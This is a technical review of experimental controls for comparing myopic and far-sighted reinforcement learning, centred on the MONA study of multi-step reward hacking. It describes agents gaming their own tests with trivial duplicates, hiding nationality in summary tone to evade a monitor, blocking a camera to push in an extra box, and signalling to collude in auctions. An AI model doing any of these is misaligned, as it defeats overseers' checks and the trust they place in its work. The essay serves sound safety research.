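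Most environments where neural networks are used are too large to solve exactly. If the experimenter can return a simulator to the same state, they can partly substitute for an exact solution by forcing each action in turn, letting the trained policy continue, and comparing the rewards that follow. This measures the response function that Schulman and colleagues defined. In the example, about 36 rollouts per action would usually be enough to detect B's real advantage of 0.3 on the next step. The rollouts come from the environment, so they do not share the errors in the planner's 4 trials. However, they measure the payoff only when the trained policy chooses the later actions, so they could miss a payoff that depends on different later actions.

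### Matching the twins

The twins still differ in competence, the scale of their returns, tuning and the number of runs. Matching competence by total long-term reward would hide the effect under study, because the far-sighted policy should earn more if the payoff is real. It is fairer to compare competence on tasks where both objectives favour the same actions, such as the version with the payoff moved to the present. The discounted models of Ayoub and colleagues matched the accuracy of the undiscounted baseline on several mathematics benchmarks with much shorter responses, so lower accuracy would not explain that difference in length.

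The experimenter can match return scale by adjusting the coefficients of entropy bonuses and KL penalties, as in the robot's choice between two aisles. No single scaling factor works for every choice, because γ shrinks later rewards more than early ones. Rewards with different discounts need particular care. Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for correctness but not the one for formatting. With γ = 0.999 and 1,000 reasoning tokens, for example, a correct answer would keep 37 per cent of its value, so formatting would count 2.7 times as much relative to correctness. A change in behaviour could then come from the new balance between the two rewards.

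Giving both twins the same hyperparameters, such as learning rate and network size, does not make the comparison fair if the researchers chose them for a high γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving each algorithm a comparable chance to perform well, which may require different settings. *Average-DICE* (2025) introduces a method for correcting data collected by another policy and reports that the method would need retuning for each discount factor.

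Tuning can matter more than random variation between runs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 offline algorithms on 114 data sets. Performance varied more across hyperparameter settings than across random seeds in 92 per cent of the algorithm and data set combinations examined. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so extra seeds cannot make up for poor settings. For continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Among the best quarter of settings, performance varied about as much across settings as across seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reducing one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods on one task from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of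 a rival.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) describes a tuning protocol that could be adapted for twins. Each method got 30 tuning trials, with 20 seeds per trial, and the final evaluation used 100 new seeds on three of the four tasks. The search also covered the discount factor, which a comparison of twins would have to keep fixed because tuning could otherwise make the myopic twin far-sighted again.

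Tuning can cause a similar problem if the experimenter chooses the twin's settings by long-term reward, because the search will favour runs that happened to keep a rewarding delayed-payoff strategy. Krueger and colleagues saw this kind of selection when population-based training copied the more successful learners. The experimenter should therefore tune each twin on its own discounted objective, with the same number of trials for each.

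Once the settings are fixed, the number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. For a difference Δ between two groups whose scores have standard deviation σ across seeds, the usual calculation for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power is

seeds per group = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, gives 16 seeds per group for detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points. The crossed design compares two differences, so with the same variation in all four cells it needs twice as many seeds per cell. A 5-point effect would take about 126 runs in total, compared with 32 for a comparison of two groups. Large effects on a yes-or-no behaviour take fewer runs to detect. In the two-action example, where both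 cells at γ = 0 are always zero, about 28 data sets per cell would be enough.

Very small samples can also look more reliable than they are. *CRAX* found that the 95 per cent confidence interval shrank from about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval with three seeds was narrower than with 20, because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

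Running more seeds only tests whether a difference is repeatable. When B has no delayed advantage, payoff timing would not be the right explanation for the 36.3-point gap even if a thousand runs confirmed it.

### What to run first on a limited budget

An experimenter with little money should start with the checks that need no new training. If the environment is small, it can be solved exactly at both discount factors. Otherwise, forced rollouts can show whether the behaviour brings any later reward. If exact planning finds no payoff, payoff timing can't explain why the myopic twin lacks the behaviour, so the explanation must lie in learning. If rollouts find no payoff, that conclusion is only provisional, since the payoff may depend on different later actions.

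If the behaviour has a later payoff, the next step is to tune both twins and repeat the original comparison with new data and seeds. Poor settings would waste these runs, and a behaviour that appeared once by luck may disappear without any change to γ. After that, the most useful new runs keep γ high but remove the link between the behaviour and the later reward. They show how much of the behaviour remains when it no longer leads to that reward. This one new group of runs can be enough, because the experimenter already has results for both discount factors with the payoff in place, and if the myopic twin has γ = 0, its behaviour without the payoff is often easy to predict.

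When the twin lacks the behaviour, the next step is a group of runs with the payoff moved to the present, to check that the twin could have learned it. If the behaviour remains common after its payoff is removed, more data is worth collecting because it can show whether overfitting is responsible. A γ sweep needs many groups of runs and makes sense only when the experimenter knows the payoff's size and delay well enough to predict the threshold and has enough data to locate it. Other regularizers can come last because they need their own tuning and must be matched in strength, and if the behaviour disappears, the experimenter still won't know whether the regularizer removed a mistake or a real strategy.

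## What did published comparisons of myopic and far-sighted training control for?

In the most detailed published comparison, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents both with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some reward hacks take a single action, such as flattering a user who then gives a high rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would earn the high reward without the others. MONA targets only multi-step hacks, because in single-step training an action earns no reward for setting up a later one.

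The ordinary agents learned multi-step hacks and the MONA agents did not. The natural explanation is that ordinary agents learned them because the hacks earned reward later, but the difference could also arise because single-step training changes how well an agent learns. The study's three environments vary considerably in how well they rule out this second explanation.

### How MONA uses the reward

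A MONA agent maximizes r_I + r_A at each step, where r_I is the action's immediate reward and r_A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Training on immediate reward alone would teach the warehouse robot to skip its recharging stop. If the overseer foresees the later deliveries and adds their discounted value of 1.81, recharging is worth +0.81 even in single-step training.

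Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect approval, single-step training yields a policy optimal for the whole task. If the approval reflects the prospects of an imperfect expert, the policy does at least as well as that expert. A MONA agent is therefore myopic only towards payoffs that the overseer's approval does not count. For the method to work, the approval must come from the overseer's predictions, not from the action's observed results.

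With neural networks, the researchers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes and then apply an ordinary policy-gradient update. In their main comparisons, both agents get the same reward at every step, including the approval, so neither has better information about what the overseer wants. But the returns still differ, because ordinary training counts all later rewards toward the first action's return, which makes that return larger and noisier.

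Two of the environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and last only two steps. No steps follow the second action, so its objective is the same in both methods. Any difference between the agents has to start with how they learn the first action.

### Writing easy tests

In the coding task, the agent writes ten tests for a short Python problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for the code is the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The data set has 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini could already solve such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

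Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 10 seeds. The agent given ordinary training earned more training reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests.

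Easy tests increase the second reward because they are simpler to pass and allow shorter code. Cutting an answer from 300 to 50 characters adds 0.5 to that reward, as much as passing five more of the ten tests. An agent that wrote easy tests would get more reward on almost any problem, including ones it had never seen, so a false positive like the one in the two-action example is unlikely.

Writing easy tests loses almost no reward at the first step, since ten copies of a correct test can still get a full rating, so it is not strictly a delayed-payoff strategy. The threshold for γ is therefore close to zero, and a twin with γ = 0.5 would probably have learned to do the same. Only a limit of one step, or γ = 0, removes the incentive completely.

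The reason the MONA agent kept writing varied tests is less clear. The reward for the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. MONA trains the tests on this small reward alone, while ordinary training also credits them with the code reward. If the algorithm included a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model, it would keep MONA's tests much closer to their starting point than ordinary training would. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because parts of the training procedure are proprietary. The researchers confirmed that both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA did not avoid these hacks just because it never found them.

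A crossed design would have been easy to add, because each problem came with 10 to 20 reliable tests that the researchers could have used to reward the code during training. The agent's own tests would then not have affected how strictly its code was judged. If an ordinary agent had still written ten copies of an easy test, the later reward could not have been the reason.

The researchers chose hyperparameters so that both methods worked, and did not tune for any particular measure. This guards against comparing a working method with an obviously broken one, but it does not ensure that each method was tuned equally for its own objective. They also kept the number of problems fixed at 649. The seeds changed only the order of the data and the random choice of tokens, so a quirk of those problems would have affected all 10 runs.

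The comparison also lacks an ordinary agent with stronger regularization. Farquhar and colleagues discuss KL penalties and early stopping as existing defences against reward hacking, but object that distance from the original policy has no direct connection to danger, and that the right strength is hard to judge when nobody can detect the hack. Those are reasonable objections to relying on a KL penalty for safety, but an ordinary agent with a stronger penalty would still be a useful control. If the penalty kept its tests as close to the original model's as MONA's are, the comparison would show how much of the difference comes from staying near the starting point.

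### Swapping the applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the agent summarizes a made-up loan application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The designers want the decision to ignore nationality, so a monitor penalizes any reference to it in the summary. But they built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that conveys nationality in the summary without the monitor detecting it can average 1.

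Farquhar and colleagues ran five seeds per method. The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, and neither triggered the monitor. A score above 0.4 suggests that information about nationality is getting through, but it does not show how the agent makes its decisions.

To test that directly, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that earned the reward. An agent's reward would fall from 1 to −1 on the altered applications if it decided only by nationality, and would stay at 0.4 if it used only cash flow. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' hardly changed. The second step never sees the application, so it must have got the information from the summary. The ordinary agents conveyed it by tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for applicants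 of one nationality.

The swap gives much stronger evidence than a comparison of scores, because only one input changes. It also makes an accident of the data an unlikely explanation, because the link between nationality and reward is part of the process that generated the applications and would hold in new ones. The swap cannot show why the MONA agents did not learn the same code. They may have had no incentive to, or single-step training may have taught the summary step very little. The monitor's penalty was almost zero from early in training, which left MONA with little reward to learn from at that step.

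In one experiment, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The ordinary agent still did not mention it, which they attribute to the original model's reluctance to do so. A MONA agent's response to that bonus would have been a good measure of how readily its summary step learned, but they describe only the ordinary agent's response.

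Another experiment fills most of this gap, although the researchers ran it for a different purpose. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it decide the application, and used the reward for that decision as the approval, so a biased summary could be rewarded immediately. The MONA agents now learned to convey nationality through tone, and swapping the nationality changed their decisions. Single-step training can therefore teach the behaviour when the reward is immediate, so a general inability to learn it cannot explain why the MONA agents lacked it before.

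Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the same result that approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking. The result also raised the question of whether the original hack needed two coordinated steps, so they compared each agent's reward with the reward a frozen model earned from the same summaries. Early in ordinary training the gap was small, so the agent was mostly exploiting the way an untrained model reads a summary. Later the gap grew to about half of the agent's reward, as the agent learned to decode hints that the frozen model missed. Stopping training early would therefore have shown a biased summary but very little coordination.

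### Exact planning in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, has longer episodes and no language model. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid gets a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if a camera detects a box falling in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, so blocking the camera earns more total reward whenever there is time to do it.

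Farquhar and colleagues solved this task by value iteration. The method starts with a value of zero for every state, and each update adds one more step of reward. Stopping after M updates gives the best action for an optimization horizon of M, and they varied M from 1 to 50. The algorithm uses the true transition probabilities and rewards, so the planning is exact.

At a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Errors from limited data cannot explain this change, so it is the study's clearest evidence that a longer horizon can itself create the incentive for a hack.

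The experiment also includes full-horizon planning without the reward for blocking the camera. To construct the approval, the researchers computed the best policy for a corrected reward, which subtracts 1 for a second box instead of adding 1. That policy pushed in one box and stopped, so a far-sighted planner in the same gridworld does not tend to block the camera once doing so no longer increases its reward.

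If the payoff explanation is right, a hack that takes more steps should also need a longer horizon. The researchers tested this with four partly transparent boxes, varying whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the agent needed more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Larger grids also raised the horizon needed for both the hack and the intended behaviour.

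The published formula for an M-step horizon adds the approval once, at the end of the window, but the description of the tabular version adds it to the reward at every step. In the tabular version, a longer window therefore contains more approval as well as more reward, which complicates the sweep. The run without approval avoids this problem because only the horizon changes.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Suppose that pushing in one box takes 6 steps, and blocking the camera to push in both takes 15. With a horizon below 6, the agent fails because no reward is within its horizon, so the absence of hacking only reflects incompetence. From 6 to 14, it pushes in one box and has no incentive to hack, and from 15 it hacks. In practice, starting positions vary, so an average over them mixes cases where the agent is incompetent with cases where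 it is capable but has no incentive to hack.

Very noisy approval caused more hacking than no approval. A single-step agent relies entirely on the approval, so it follows errors in it as readily as good advice. Even an agent that plans exactly can exploit a mistake in the reward it receives.

A longer horizon does not always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps, in which a single-step agent takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, while a two-step agent takes the lower path and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals. With these rewards, the upper path is better by 2 over one step, worse by 18 over two, and better by 182 over all three. An experimenter who compared only horizons of 1 and 3 would see no difference. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon may start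 a long hack because the first half earns enough by itself.

### Exploration and competence

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the gridworld comparison with PPO, which learns from samples with a neural network. Averaged over 10 runs, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA hacked in none and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent, so MONA clearly did not avoid the hack through incompetence. However, Heath describes ordinary PPO as maximizing the environment's reward and does not mention approval. If ordinary PPO received no approval reward, the two agents differed in their rewards as well as their horizons.

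A MONA agent might also avoid hacking because the approval steers it away before it ever blocks the camera. The researchers therefore started MONA from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed when starting from scratch. They show the best of three runs and report that the others were similar. Failure to discover the hack therefore cannot explain why this agent stopped using it. But the approval favoured pushing in one box, so the result does not show whether the agent would have stopped hacking if it had merely stopped being rewarded for it.

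Heath replaced the perfect approval with an imperfect one. Two classifiers estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference served as the approval. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. To interpret the absence of hacking, we would need the hacking rate of an ordinary agent after the same 1,536 steps. The 91.5 per cent figure cannot serve as that baseline because it comes from a far longer run. The rates from the released data are also not an independent replication of the PPO training, though Heath did rerun the tabular version.

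Farquhar and colleagues also describe an environment in which the comparison failed. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit on what an item was worth to it, and each had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. Both would do far better if they let the agent with the higher limit win each auction for a penny than if they bid each other up. The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to find this arrangement and MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to miss it.

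Agents trained with either method ended up bidding to the limit. The ordinary agents tried to cooperate during training. Some signaled with their opening bid, using 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one, and their rewards rose when they did. But the cooperation never became stable. The researchers attribute this to long episodes and to two agents learning at once. The matching outcome is a false negative, and the researchers could recognize it only because they had designed the payoff themselves.

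The table compares the experiments on which MONA's case rests.

| Control | Coding | Loans | Gridworld, exact planning | Gridworld, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted training without the payoff | No | No | Yes | No |
| Payoff moved to the present | No | Yes | No | No |
| Payoff made to take more steps | No | No | Yes | No |
| No estimation error | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training that starts from the hack | No | No | Not needed | Yes |
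| Amount of data varied | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Far-sighted agent regularized in another way | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Runs per method | 10 | 5 | Not applicable | 10 |

### Is overfitting the same as reward hacking?

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Jiang and colleagues on short horizons and overfitting. In their view, reward hacking comes from a badly specified reward, while overfitting comes from a failure to generalize to the environment where the agent will work. An agent can therefore hack its reward even if it generalizes perfectly.

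They are right on this point, because the exact planner in the gridworld makes no estimation errors and still blocks the camera. An experimenter can distinguish overfitting from reward hacking by scoring a policy with the training reward on new problems. A policy that overfits will lose much of its advantage there, while one that hacks the reward will keep it. In the coding task, the published curves show high reward during training and poor results on better tests. Either problem could produce that gap, although the ten identical tests in the transcripts make the cause fairly obvious. Scoring the same policies with the training reward on the 500 evaluation problems would settle it.

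But a shorter horizon may affect both failures, even if the distinction between them is sound. In the language-model tasks, we cannot tell from the definitions alone how much of the MONA agents' behaviour came from the missing incentive and how much from the change in learning.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Some critics doubt that a myopic objective changes an agent's incentives as much as the name implies. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues cite, Richard Ngo mainly argues that a myopic training objective need not produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer's approval reflects an action's long-term consequences, the agent has to predict those consequences to earn approval. An agent trained on perfect approval and one trained on the true reward over a long horizon would both need to estimate the same long-term values.

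Ngo also argues that approval can be converted into an ordinary reward with the same optimal policy. Let A(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, here including any immediate reward. The converted reward is

A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state, s′. Suppose that an action has an approval of 5 and the best action in the next state has an approval of 4. With γ = 0.9, the converted reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, and gets back to 5. The same holds in every state, so the far-sighted agent and the single-step agent rank all actions identically.

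This does not contradict the MONA results, because the ordinary agents in those experiments added up the unconverted rewards over the whole episode, which gave them a different optimal policy. Agents given the same supervision can therefore still have different objectives.

The conversion could also serve as a control, although Ngo did not propose it as one. An experimenter could train a single-step agent on the approval and a far-sighted agent on the converted reward. Their incentives would match exactly, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from learning. If only the far-sighted agent hacked, the cause could not be a delayed payoff that it alone was trained to pursue.

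Ngo also objects that the overseer can be manipulated. Suppose that a series of actions misleads the overseer about how good the final state is. If the overseer sees the whole series before approving each step, every step earns approval and training reinforces them all, just as ordinary training would. Similarly, in the loan experiment with the frozen model, approval based on outcomes restored the hack. Defenders of myopic training reply that its main benefit is making disastrous plans less likely. They argue that a small mistake in a reward can make such a plan optimal over a long horizon, whereas an overseer who judges each action separately is less likely to approve its steps. Comparing two horizons with a fixed reward does not test this claim, because the claim is about the mistakes overseers make.

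### Comparisons beyond MONA

Krueger and colleagues kept γ at 0 and varied other parts of training. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives 0.5 more reward now and cooperating gives 1 more in the next round. Plain Q-learning ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect.

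The agents cooperated because they averaged rewards over spells of cooperation and defection. During a spell of cooperation, most actions were cooperative and earned about 0, because the previous action had been cooperative too. During a spell of defection, most actions were defections and earned about −0.5. On average, cooperating could therefore look as good as defecting, although defecting would have earned more in any given round. This happened even though the agents gave no weight to the delayed payoff of cooperation.

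Population-based training had a similar effect even when it scored learners on a single round. To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying of successful learners with an outer algorithm that maximized total reward over a chosen number of rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when that number was greater than one, as we would expect if the agents were learning to cooperate for the later reward.

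They also rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This resembles the control that keeps the later reward but makes it independent of the action, and it leaves γ unchanged. With rotation, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. Under population-based training, cooperation fell almost to the level seen without such training, except that small populations with frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. But rotation breaks both the misleading correlation and the real incentive, so its success does not show which one caused the cooperation.

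In a simulated news recommender, the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy, which helps separate the effects of incentives from those of competence. Above 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. Below that level it changed them less, so comparing only weak learners would have led to the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect.

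Myopia may also remove an incentive to avoid harm. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalized simulated recommenders for shifting users' preferences. With reinforcement learning over a longer horizon, preferences stayed closer to where they had started and to how they would have developed naturally. Myopic recommenders, which optimized the penalized objective greedily, behaved somewhat arbitrarily. Training that ignores later penalties does not discourage a recommendation that will change users' preferences several steps later. A harmful behaviour that appears only in the myopic policy may therefore occur because that policy ignores later penalties.

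Ayoub and colleagues and *Learning to Explore* also varied γ in language-model experiments, but neither set of experiments concerned a suspected reward hack. A limited search found no replication of MONA's language-model experiments and no study that tracked a suspected delayed-payoff strategy while varying γ and the strength of regularization separately.
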